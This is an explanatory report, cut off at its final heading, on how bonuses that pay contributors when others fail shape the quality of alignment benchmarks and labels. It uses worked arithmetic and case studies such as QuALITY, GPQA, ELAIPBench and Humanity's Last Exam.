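# Paying contributors to defeat one another when collecting alignment data

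## Why data collectors pay people to make others fail

Developers and researchers use alignment data to test whether AI systems behave as people intend, and to train them to do so. Most of these systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots. Much of the data comes from paid workers, who write exam questions, try to provoke a model into misbehaving, or mark which of two replies is better. Many earn a fixed sum per item or per hour. Some projects add a bonus that a contributor collects only if somebody else does badly: a person answers the contributor's question wrongly, a model gives a bad reply, a judge is convinced by a false argument, or a competing reviewer scores lower. This kind of payment has no settled name, so this report uses the term "defeat bonus".

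Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that having a person compare replies costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while the same judgement from a strong model costs less than a cent. It also gives a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while model-made data is consistent but has biases that spread to whatever developers train on it. The lower bias is a reason to keep paying people, but also to examine how they are paid, because a payment rule that pushes every contributor in the same direction makes human data biased too.

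### How people make the data

A writer composes each test question and records an answer key, which is the answer that counts as correct. A validator answers the question, which gives the project some idea of how hard it is and whether the key is right. A reviewer judges the question's quality instead of answering it. The finished set of questions is a benchmark, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

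Red teaming means trying to make a model behave badly to find its faults. The red-teamer types requests, coaxes the model, changes approach, and saves the conversation. Someone then has to judge whether the model's reply was harmful.

Preference data consists of people's judgements of which of two replies is better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, and then adjust the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that annotators differ among themselves and that no true label exists for each comparison. Developers therefore cannot check a preference against an answer key.

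*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sorts the decisions that data collectors make before a project starts into four groups: whom to recruit, what to ask them, how to confirm that the labels are valid, and how to combine labels that disagree. Technical reports often justify these choices only partially or not at all. Pay affects all four groups, though it is not one of them.

### What flat pay buys

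Flat pay gives writers a reason to write the easiest questions that will be accepted, because they earn the same amount for less work. The baseline task in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), a study of how to collect difficult language questions, paid $3.50 for two questions. The researchers estimated that reading the passage closely and writing two challenging questions would take 12 to 15 minutes, which works out to $14 to $17.50 an hour. A writer who skims the first paragraph and asks who the hero is and where he lives might finish in four minutes and earn $52.50 an hour.

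*WebQA* (2021), which introduced a set of questions over text and images, reports that crowdworkers are usually driven by income and stick to one pattern of answers once they find it lucrative. The project therefore paid bonuses for unconventional thinking. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers on a flat rate lose nothing by accepting a borderline item, so rational reviewers drift into "lazy consensus".

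Some projects can use easy questions. *Crowdsourcing Question-Answer Meaning Representations* (2017) called for questions whose answers a sentence states "obviously and explicitly". Workers earned 20 cents for a basic set, then 6 cents for the first extra question that passed validation, 9 for the next and 12 for the one after. The bonus rewarded workers for writing more valid questions but not harder ones, which was appropriate for the project's purpose.

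Tests of strong models need difficult questions, because a question that every model answers correctly cannot show which model is better. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, an older general-knowledge exam. Jin and colleagues cite an audit that estimated errors in 6.5% of its questions, so faulty questions could account for much of the remaining gap. Difficult questions also take longer to write as models improve. A linguist who helped train OpenAI's models told Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information (*OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*) that he could find three or four tasks a week that defeated o3, but only one or two that defeated its successor, GPT-5.

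Research on supervision needs hard questions for a different reason. To test whether people can oversee a model that knows more than they do, researchers give a supervisor questions that the researchers can answer but the supervisor can't. If the supervisor could have answered unaided, a good result isn't evidence that the supervision method works. A supervisor who reaches the right answer will also be marked wrong if the answer key is mistaken. The questions therefore need to be hard and have correct answers, but flat pay gives writers no reason to spend more time on either than it takes to get a question accepted.

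### The general pay rule

Difficulty is hard to judge by looking at a question, especially for whoever already knows the answer. What a project can observe is somebody trying and failing. Defeat bonuses turn that observation into money:

pay = base + bonus × (opponent failed) × (item passed the validity check)

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so the contributor gets the bonus only when both statements are true. The validity check tests the item itself, for example by requiring independent experts to agree that the answer key is right. This check is needed because people can get a question wrong either because it is hard or because it is flawed. When the answer key is wrong, the validators who know the subject best are the most likely to be marked wrong.

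The opponent can be any of four:

- An answering validator. The writer earns the bonus when other people get the question wrong, as the writers of *QuALITY* (2021) did when hurried readers missed a question that careful ones confirmed.
- A model. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) a writer earned $2 per question and another dollar for fooling the model. Red-teaming bonuses fit here too, with a harmful reply in place of a wrong answer.
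- A judge. A persuader who argues for a wrong answer earns the bonus when the judge picks it.
- A rival reviewer. Two reviewers assess the same item and the higher score takes the prize, which makes the scheme a tournament. Jin and colleagues pay reviewers this way, provided that the winning score clears a minimum.

Whether the rule produces hard questions depends on how long each kind of question takes to write and how often it earns the bonus. Suppose a hard question takes 15 minutes longer to write than an easy one, and the writer values that time at $3. The hard question defeats the validator 70% of the time and always passes the check. A broken question takes no longer to write than an easy one and defeats the validator 90% of the time, but only one in five passes the check, so it earns the bonus 18% of the time. An easy question defeats the validator 5% of the time, through carelessness.

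| Type of question | Cost of extra time | Chance of the bonus | Expected gain, $5 bonus | Expected gain, $10 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $0 | 5% | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Hard and correct | $3 | 70% | $0.50 | $4.00 |
| Broken | $0 | 18% | $0.90 | $1.80 |

With a $5 bonus, the broken question pays best. The hard question pays more once the bonus passes about $5.77, which is its $3 of extra cost divided by the 52-percentage-point difference in the chance of winning. Without the validity check, the broken question takes no time and wins 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the hard one. No bonus can then make the hard question pay more, and raising the bonus increases the broken question's advantage.

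The opponent also has to try to answer correctly. A validator who clicks at random makes easy questions look hard and earns the writer an undeserved bonus. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* paid writers when validators failed, so it also tested the validators with questions whose answers were already known. These made up about a tenth of the validation work. Validators earned an extra 50 cents for getting at least 80% of them right and were disqualified if they fell below 60%.

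### Incentives and equilibria

An incentive is something that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person choosing. For example, suppose a father asks his two daughters separately when the film they had just seen ended. He gives them an incentive to match their answers by promising each an ice cream if they do.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone. If both sisters plan to give the true time, neither gains by lying, because their answers would no longer match. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, called a truthful equilibrium. But the sisters could also agree beforehand to say "nine o'clock" whatever happened. Neither gains by breaking that agreement alone, so it is also an equilibrium, but the father would learn nothing from their answers. Peer prediction, which scores people's reports against one another when the truth cannot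 be checked, has to deal with this second kind of equilibrium.

If the father looks up the real time and gives each girl an ice cream when her sister gets it wrong, each girl gains by misleading the other on the way home. A defeat bonus always creates this temptation, so the design must let contributors act on it only by writing harder questions.

### When a performance bonus raises quality

Paying people to make others fail assumes that they respond to bonuses with better work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where workers do small tasks for a stated price. The bonuses rewarded good work and did not depend on anyone else's failure, so the study only addresses whether bonuses increase effort.

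In the main experiment, 1,000 workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers planted in an article. The researchers offered everyone 50 cents. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and they caught 1.3 more on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally found just as many on average, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with an average of 97 cents for workers with the conditional bonus.

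One result complicates the case against flat pay. Ho and colleagues told some workers that finding just one mistake would guarantee them the 50 cents. Among workers offered no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than the others. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can reject work and pay nothing, so workers on flat pay seem to act as if they had to meet an unstated standard.

The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact threshold for earning it. A five-cent bonus had almost no effect, and each additional dollar was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found, with diminishing returns. Thresholds of 25% and 75% gave similar gains, though the evidence for the lower one was weaker. A 100% threshold gave no clear gain over no bonus, perhaps because some workers gave up.

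The researchers then tried other tasks. When workers had to spot differences between pairs of pictures, a conditional bonus beat every other scheme, including a flat payment of the same maximum amount. The bonus made no significant difference in handwriting transcription, but workers without one already got 95.2% of the words right and had little room to improve. Audio transcription left more room, because the clips had heavily accented speakers and workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right. None of three bonus schemes helped there either.

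Ho and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that a bonus helps only on "effort-responsive" tasks, where more effort can produce better work. They used time as a rough measure of effort. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more spelling mistakes found and 0.17 more picture pairs judged correctly, but time and quality had no significant relation in the two transcription tasks. Correlations from four tasks do not prove the explanation, and the researchers say that this part of their work is not causal. The explanation does fit the audio result well, since replaying a recording may not help a listener make out an unclear word.

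They also put the worker's choice into a formula. A worker picks the quality *q* that maximises

*U*(*q*) = *p* · Pr(base | *q*) + *b* · Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*)

where *p* is the base pay, *b* the bonus and *c*(*q*) the cost of working to that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses about what the requester will accept. With only two levels of quality, high and low, the bonus changes the outcome when the extra cost of high quality is more than the base pay alone would justify, but less than base and bonus together would. If good work costs too much, the worker passes up the bonus. If it costs very little, the worker would have done it anyway.

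Writers probably produce better questions when they try harder, but only up to the limit of what they know. Past that limit, question writing looks more like the audio task. Someone who knows no physics can't stump a physicist with a valid question by trying harder, but they can quickly write a confusing one, and if the validity check is weak, that question can earn the defeat bonus.

Later studies mostly agree that bonuses help a little, under some conditions. UCLA Anderson Review's *Trying Out Bonus-Pay Theory on Unsupervised, Low-Skill Tasks* describes another experiment on finding spelling mistakes, which Nur Kaynar and Auyon Siddiq ran with 500 Mechanical Turk workers. When base pay was low, raising the bonus from 10 cents to a dollar increased the share of workers who earned it from 21% to 36% in the largest group. When base pay was already a dollar, the share rose only from 34% to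 37%. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports that a bonus for accuracy raised accuracy by 3%, but the work took longer.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI help, a related field that hires the same kind of worker as alignment data collection. Of the 88 studies that described their pay, 47 combined a base with a bonus. Researchers mostly set the base by rule of thumb, without explaining the amount.

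In the survey reported in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73% of workers said that bonuses make them try harder. Some added a condition that the experiments could not easily show, which is that the requester must have a good reputation, because a promised bonus may arrive late or never. Defeat bonuses require more trust in the requester than most bonuses do, because a question writer usually has to take the requester's word that the validators got the answer right, whereas a proofreader has some idea of how many mistakes she caught.

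## How a writer is paid when other people answer wrongly

The project has to trust the writer about which answer is correct. A defeat bonus makes that risky, because the writer who collects the bonus also records the answer key used to judge whether the validator has failed.

### Why a false key pays better

If a validator picks the right answer to a four-option question 60% of the time and spreads the errors evenly over the other three options, each wrong option gets 13.3% of the answers. When the writer records the true answer as the key, the validator misses it 40% of the time. When the writer records a wrong option instead, the validator misses it 86.7% of the time, because only 13.3% of the answers match the key. With a bonus of $1.20 for each miss, the writer earns an average of 48 cents with an honest key and $1.04 with a false one.

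More generally, if a share *p*ₖ of validators choose option *k*, a writer who records *k* as the key wins the bonus with probability 1 − *p*ₖ. The most profitable key is therefore the option that the fewest validators choose, which is almost never the true one. Hiring better validators strengthens the incentive to record a false key. If validators are right 90% of the time, a writer wins the bonus 10% of the time with a correct key and 96.7% of the time with a false one.

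This can happen even when the writer is honest. A writer who can't decide between two options earns more by marking the less popular one as correct. A writer who gets the answer key wrong through haste earns more than a careful colleague, and the payment looks like a reward for writing a difficult question.

### What two experts change

Suppose the project also asks two independent experts to answer the question without seeing the key, and pays the bonus only if both match it. Each expert is right 80% of the time and also spreads errors evenly across the three wrong options. When the key is true, both experts match it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). When the key is false, each matches it 6.7% of the time, so both match it in about one of every 225 such questions.

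| Answer key | Validator misses it | Both experts match it | Chance of a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40% | 64% | 25.6% |
| False | 86.7% | 0.44% | 0.39% |

A writer now earns the bonus about 66 times as often with an honest key as with a false one. But the check also costs honest writers money, because at least one expert errs on 36% of sound questions. To keep an honest writer's average reward the same as before, the project would have to raise the bonus by about 56%, from $1.20 to roughly $1.88.

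The table treats all questions as equally hard, but in practice the ones validators get wrong tend to be harder for experts too. Suppose half the questions are easy, with validators right 90% of the time and experts 95%, and half are hard, with validators right 30% of the time and experts 65%. The averages are still 60% and 80%. A true key then earns the bonus on 9% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, so writers have a reason to write hard questions, especially ones that experts can still answer. If validators are right 25% of the time and experts only 40%, the chance of a bonus drops to 12%.

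### When experts share a mistake

Experts who are right 80% of the time may be hard to find. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Across everything the project collected, experts answering one another's questions agreed with the writer's key 65% of the time, according to a post by one of its authors on an NYU website. From the responses, the researchers found that in a quarter of the disagreements the expert had admitted or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raised the figure to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions might have been flawed.

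If experts are right 65% of the time, the chance of a bonus in the example becomes 17% for a true key and 1.2% for a false one, so the honest writer still does far better. This protection comes mainly from the experts' errors being independent, since two experts who err independently seldom choose the same wrong option.

Shared misconceptions remove that protection. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, and everyone who errs chooses it. A writer who records that answer as the key wins 2.4% of the time with experts who are each 80% accurate, about six times as often as before. If the two experts trained on the same textbook and always err together, the writer wins 12% of the time with the false key and 32% with the true one.

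If most people hold the misconception, a false key earns the bonus more often than a true one. If 60% of experts and validators believe the tempting answer and 40% know the truth, a false key earns the bonus 14.4% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) and a true key 9.6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6). When experts and validators are equally likely to hold the misconception, this happens whenever more than half of them hold it. A writer who knows the true answer then expects to earn less by marking it correct, and adding more experts from the same background makes this worse.

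Agreement can also hide flaws in the question itself. The NYU post describes a GPQA question on quantum computing with errors in its wording and in a formula. One expert accepted the writer's answer and liked the question, while a second pointed out the wording error. A physicist who later contacted the project could tell which option the writer meant by checking what conditions the answer had to satisfy. Experts can therefore choose the recorded option even when a careful examiner would have sent the question back.

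Most tests of AI models use GPQA's "diamond" set, which includes a question only if both experts answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. The author estimated that between 74% and 100% of the set's questions are sound and guessed that the true share was near the top of that range, but had not measured how often experts agree for the wrong reason.

Newer models' scores give some indirect evidence that fewer than a quarter of the answer keys are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 198 diamond questions, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the test "clearly saturated". If a quarter of the keys were wrong, a model that answered on the merits could hardly match so many. It might still match some wrong keys, either because it has learned to predict writers'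 mistakes, a possibility the author raises, or because the published answers were in its training data.

### The two groups of readers in QuALITY

The *QuALITY* project was designed to test whether models can understand long texts, mostly science-fiction stories and magazine articles. The models of the time did so poorly that their results couldn't have shown writers which questions were harder, so the project used people as opponents. It used one group of readers to measure difficulty and another to check the answer keys.

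The researchers hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. A writer read a passage, wrote ten questions with four options each, and earned $12.50. Five readers then attempted each question under a time limit. They read the question and options first, saw the passage for 40 seconds, and had five more seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. That was long enough to skim or search for a keyword. Another three to five readers worked without a time limit. They read the whole passage, answered the questions, and judged whether each question had a single best answer.

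The writer earned another $1.20 for a question if it met three conditions:

- most of the untimed readers chose the writer's answer;
- most of the untimed readers judged the question answerable and unambiguous;
- most of the timed readers got it wrong.

On average, 4.2 of a writer's ten questions qualified, which brought the pay for a passage to $17.54, or about $21 an hour. The conditions require majorities, not unanimity, which is better for honest writers. In the earlier example with 80% experts, requiring two out of three to match the key instead of two out of two would raise an honest writer's chance of a bonus from 26% to 36%, but a false key's chance only from 0.4% to 1.1%.

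The timed readers had the opposite incentive to the writer. They earned $2.25 for ten questions plus 20 cents for each correct answer, and if all five got a question right, the writer missed out on $1.20. The researchers supplied one question in ten, which they designed to be answerable in 45 seconds. The readers got 83.8% of these right, so their wrong answers on the other questions were mostly not due to lack of effort.

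Untimed readers earned $6.50 for a passage with 20 questions, plus 50 cents for each question where their answer and their judgment of its clarity both matched the majority. They had no stake in whether a question was hard. The answer the writer marked correct counted as one vote towards the final answer but could not break a tie.

One safeguard favoured the writers. If a reader disagreed with the writers' answer keys on at least 40% of a passage's questions, the researchers assumed that the reader had misunderstood the passage and replaced the answers with someone else's. That makes sense when the reader was careless, but it would also discard the answers of a careful reader whose passage had many wrong keys, and those are the answers the project most needs. For ten passages that repeatedly failed this test, the researchers suspected that a writer was at fault and kept all the answers.

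The timed readers improved from answering 39.5% of the writers' questions correctly in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they had found better ways to search. This made the bonus harder to earn. If all questions were equally hard and the five readers erred independently, at least three of them would answer wrongly on 69% of questions at the first round's accuracy, but on only 35% at the last round's. Questions vary in difficulty, so the real drop was probably smaller, but a writer whose work stayed just as good could still have earned less in bonuses. A project that keeps the same validators for months may need to raise the bonus as they learn.

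The checks found few wrong answer keys, as the final answer differed from the writer's in about 4% of the 7,620 questions. The project removed questions without a majority answer or with an ambiguous one, which left 6,737, or 88%. Half of these were questions that most of the timed readers answered wrongly, and they form a subset called QuALITY-HARD.

The researchers then asked new readers to answer 367 of the questions, with three people on each. The majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time overall, 97.0% on the easier half and 89.1% on the hard half. Some of the 11% of mismatches on the hard half must be readers' mistakes, since these questions are harder, but some may come from bad keys or unclear wording that was not caught in the check. The earlier untimed readers had also been slightly less likely to call a hard question answerable and unambiguous (92.8%, against 95.1% for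 an easy one). Selecting questions that people miss seems to have made the set slightly more ambiguous.

It is less clear whether the bonus produced questions that require understanding the whole passage, as the project wanted. Readers judged that 26.1% of the hard questions needed at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7% of the easy ones. The difference is small, and readers often disagreed in these ratings. Someone with 45 seconds can get a question wrong just because the relevant paragraph is hard to find. The project also had no group of writers working without the bonus, so its results can't separate the effect of the money from the effects of careful hiring and detailed feedback.

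This checking was expensive. Each question cost $9.10, of which writing accounted for about a quarter. GPQA had a similar split, according to its author, with about 30 minutes of a writer's time per question followed by 90 minutes of other people's.

Researchers who study supervision have relied on the resulting questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had two people who could read a story argue for different answers to a judge who could not read it. To avoid questions with wrong answer keys, they used only QuALITY-HARD questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They also dropped questions that someone could answer from a sentence or two of the story.

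Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, filtered the hard subset in a similar way, and also required that readers had found the answer unambiguous. They reduced each question to two options, the keyed answer and the most tempting wrong one. A language model with the full story chose the keyed answer 92.5% of the time, while models that saw only the question chose it 48% of the time, no better than chance. The model had no part in setting the keys, so its accuracy is good outside evidence that most of the keys are right for the questions that passed the filter.

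### Paying for slow success

A project can also remove the motive to submit false answer keys without hiring experts. In *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) built a game in which players write true or false claims based on Wikipedia pages. Another player sees two claims and has to spot the false one. That player starts with up to 120 points and loses some as time passes and with each piece of evidence they request. If they choose correctly, the writer gets the points they lost. If they choose wrongly, neither player scores for that vote.

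The author therefore gains when someone struggles and then succeeds. With the validator from the opening example, the author would have something to collect 60% of the time if the key were true, but only 13% of the time if it were false. However, very hard questions earn the author little. An author earns more when 80% of players succeed after using half their points (an average of 48 points) than when 30% succeed after using all of them (36 points). A project that needs questions at the limit of expert ability would get too few of them under this rule.

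Players still chose wrongly 20.4% of the time, although writers gained nothing from these errors. Eisenschlos and colleagues inspected the 25 claims with the lowest estimated accuracy and found that three were incorrect. In a separate sample of 50 claims that both people and models missed, two had the wrong label and two more lacked necessary evidence. Honest mistakes are evidently concentrated among the claims that people miss, even when nobody gains from them. The game can't show how paid writers would respond, because the players were Google employees competing for points, and the researchers deliberately kept any pay separate from performance.

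### ELAIPBench pays most when the last person fails

*ELAIPBench* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a defeat bonus to collect 403 multiple-choice questions about 137 AI research papers. Ten contributors wrote the questions and ten others checked them. All twenty had published papers in the field. Writers earned a base of 30 yuan (a little over $4) per question.

The writer composed a question, recorded the correct answer and copied out the passages of the paper supporting it. Three language models then tried to answer, and if any of them succeeded, the writer had to make the question harder. Two thirds of the questions failed this test at first. Next, a validator called an evidence verifier answered the question using the writer's excerpts. If the verifier's answer matched the writer's, each earned a bonus of 30 yuan. If not, neither received the bonus, and the writer revised the question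 or the excerpts. On the first attempt, 38% of questions failed this check.

Finally, another validator, the answer verifier, received the paper without the excerpts and had 20 minutes to answer. The result determined both the pay and the question's difficulty label.

| Answer verifier's result | Label | Writer's bonus | Verifier's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right within 20 minutes | Easy | none | 30 yuan |
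| Right, but late | Moderate | 30 yuan | none |
| Wrong | Hard | 60 yuan | none |

The writer earned most when the last verifier failed, and nobody then checked whether the verifier or the key was wrong. The evidence stage offered some protection because a false key had to get past one other person. But that person earned money by matching the writer's key, whether or not it was true, and worked from excerpts the writer had chosen. Dai and colleagues kept contributors anonymous to prevent collusion, but the shared bonus encouraged this verifier to agree with the writer even without collusion.

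This protection can be weak, as the opening example shows. On a single-answer question, a false key defeats the last verifier 86.7% of the time and a true key 40%. A writer therefore earns the top bonus more often with a false key if its excerpts persuade the evidence verifier more than about 46% as often as a true key's would (40 divided by 86.7). A writer who picks the excerpts, and can revise them after a failure, might well manage that. Two experts who read the whole paper and had no share in the writer's bonus would be much harder to persuade.

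### The 209 hard questions

The last verifiers failed on 209 of the 403 questions, and these 209 became the hard set. Dai and colleagues then tested 14 models, and tested seven of them again with an instruction to reason step by step. In each of these 21 tests, the reported score on the hard set corresponds to zero, one or two correct answers out of 209.

Blind guessing should do much better than that, by this report's own calculation. Every question has four options. Some questions have exactly one right answer, which gives a guesser a 25% chance. The others have two or three right answers, and the model must pick exactly the right set. There are six ways to choose two options and four ways to choose three, so a guesser has a 10% chance. The hard set consists of the questions the verifiers missed: 38 with a single answer and 171 with two or three. Guessing would get about 27 of them right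 on average (38 × 0.25 + 171 × 0.10), and the chance of getting two or fewer is below one in a billion.

Random guessing is as likely to match a wrong recorded answer as a right one. To score so far below chance, a model has to pick the recorded answer less often than a guesser would, which would happen if it usually picked the true answer and the recorded one was wrong. Wrong recorded answers are common in at least one other exam built to defeat models, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. ELAIPBench's pay rule gave its writers a financial reason to produce them.

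Good distractors could have the same effect. The guidelines called for partial truths that would mislead a reader, and a model that picks these will score lower than one that guesses. On questions with several right answers, picking one wrong option is enough to lose the mark. But the models did well on the easy and moderate questions, which followed the same guidelines. GPT-4o, for example, answered 80% of the easy questions and 75% of the moderate ones correctly.

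The early test against three language models doesn't explain the gap either, because all 403 questions had to pass it, including those on which GPT-4o later did well.

Genuine difficulty also doesn't explain the results well. The hard label rests on one person's 20-minute attempt at a long technical paper, and some of those failures should have been ordinary slips on answerable questions. If only 20 of the 209 were slips, a model that did as well on them as on the moderate questions would have got about 15 right, but no model got more than two of the 209 right.

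Wrong keys don't fully account for the scores. If all 209 keys were false, a model that found the true answer 80% of the time and spread its errors evenly over the remaining choices would still match about six of them by chance. It also seems unlikely that more than half of a benchmark's keys are false when an evidence verifier had matched every one of them.

The remaining possible explanation is a fault in how the project selected, marked or reported the questions. Researchers at Stanford divide flawed benchmark questions into three groups: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". ELAIPBench shows signs of trouble beyond its keys. One sample question asks which approach "most effectively" deals with bad search results, but the key lists two approaches, one that combines the model's own knowledge with the retrieved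 documents and one that avoids combining them. In the results for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, the scores by question type add up to 82 correct answers, but the scores by difficulty add up to 102. The percentages for questions on language processing fit 205 questions, but the benchmark lists 220. These errors don't explain the near-zero scores, but they make a marking or labelling error more plausible.

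The most likely explanation is a mix of some wrong or ambiguous answer keys, some effective distractors, and an error or undescribed selection step that sorted the questions by whether models could answer them. We can't tell from the published totals how much each contributed. Until somebody rechecks the keys, the hard set is poor evidence that paying writers when a verifier fails produces good hard questions, or that models can't understand research papers.

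The project could have afforded a recheck in which two new experts answered each of the 209 questions from the full paper, without seeing the key. At 30 yuan per answer, this would have cost about 12,500 yuan, a quarter of what the project spent.

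## How selecting unanswered questions collects wrong answer keys

Projects that want hard questions usually keep only the ones the writers' opponents miss, and an opponent will almost always be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Wrong keys would therefore be much more common among the questions kept than among all those written, even if every writer were honest, earned a flat rate and rarely made mistakes.

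### The arithmetic of the filter

Suppose honest writers submit 1,000 questions and record the wrong answer key for 8% of them. The project tries each question on a strong model and keeps those where the model's answer doesn't match the key. The model fails to match the key on 95% of the wrongly keyed questions, because it can match only by making the writer's mistake, and on 20% of the correctly keyed ones. These numbers are invented to show the size of the effect.

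| | Submitted | Kept if the model misses 20% of sound questions | Kept if it misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Sound | 920 | 184 | 46 |
| Share with a wrong key | 8% | 29% | 62% |

In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys before filtering, and *w* and *r* are the chances that a wrongly keyed question and a sound one go unanswered, then

share of wrong keys after filtering = *e·w* / (*e·w* + (1 − *e*)·*r*)

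The last column shows the effect of a better model when the writers' error rate stays the same. The model answers more of the sound questions, so those drop out, but it matches the wrong keys no more often than before. Even if the writers halved their error rate to 4%, 44% of the keys in the set left by the better model would be wrong. If a model could answer every sound question, only faulty questions would remain.

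Many projects let a writer revise a question until the model fails. If every new version has the same 8% risk of a wrong key, 29% of the accepted questions will again have wrong keys, because the writer stops at the first version the model fails. The risk may well rise with each rewrite, as the wording becomes more contorted.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested this kind of filter on image benchmarks, where nobody was rewarded for difficult images. Keeping the images that models misclassified raised the share of wrong labels. The true share exceeded the prediction from a fitted curve, and the gap grew by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the filtering models' accuracy. The relation is loose, though. Correcting for accuracy improved the predictions for one family of models and worsened them for another.

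The same arithmetic makes unanswered questions a good place to look for mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave several models a set of statistics exams and rechecked the multiple-choice keys that at most one model had matched. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in two other exams. Most of the other questions the models missed were simply difficult or depended on an image. A failure is therefore a reason to check the key, and projects that filter for failures have more checking to do than other projects.

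### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the case that the most people have checked in this way. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI wanted a test at the limit of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers picked the winners, awarding $5,000 to each of the best 50 questions and $500 to each of the next 500, so half the money went to 50 questions. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which *Nature* later published.

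Before submitting a question, a writer had to try it on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If it was a short-answer question, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The project logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded the questions against a rubric and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews, after which organisers and reviewers approved the best for the final set. Phan and colleagues told reviewers they did not have to verify a writer's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Verifying the explanation for a question meant to challenge a specialist would often take longer, so the exemption covered many of the questions that most needed checking.

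The organisers knew that this left errors in the test, and after releasing it they offered a bounty for reporting them. The Scale Labs page still describes 3,000 questions, while the published version has 2,500.

### Why two audits disagree

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, became suspicious when it tried its agents on the biology and chemistry questions. Its audit, which combined human review with AI analysis according to The Decoder, found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions in these subjects. One answer key gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Only five atoms of it have ever been made, theory predicts that it is a solid, and published accounts of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

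FutureHouse blamed the project's incentives. Writers had to come up with questions that models would get wrong, but reviewers didn't have to confirm that the answers were right. FutureHouse thought this encouraged "gotcha" questions so convoluted that they confused the people who wrote and reviewed them.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) report lower figures in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, then passed each suspected error between the auditors, the writer and the organisers until everyone agreed. After a first round, they removed or revised the types of question that had caused problems. In a second round, on a new sample of 200 questions, they estimated the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole test. A sample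 of that size leaves a margin of about five points either way. A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%.

Most of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how many reviewers must object before a question counts as faulty. The organisers report that their figure would rise from 18% to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough. They prefer several reviewers and a reply from the question's writer, because in some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others did not.

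The two audits also looked for different things. FutureHouse asked whether the literature contradicted an answer. The organisers object that some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which nobody can look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. The first objection is a weak defence of the keys, because if outsiders can't confirm an answer, the project has to trust a writer who stood to gain a prize or a co-authorship from it.

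Auditors make mistakes too, and these can push an estimate in either direction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for people marking a model's answers, which works equally well for people checking keys. If a share *θ* of the keys is right, and auditors approve a right key with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *α*, the share they approve is

*sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*)

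Suppose that 18% of keys are wrong, and that a lone auditor approves 90% of the right keys and 10% of the wrong ones. The auditor then approves 75.6% of all keys and reports an error rate of 24.4%. A panel that hears the writer's reply will withdraw many mistaken objections of this kind, but a persuasive writer may also get it to drop some valid ones. If the true rate were 24% and writers persuaded the panel to dismiss a quarter of the real faults, the panel would report 18%, so the published totals are consistent with a true error rate of either 18% or 24%.

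### Repairing the test

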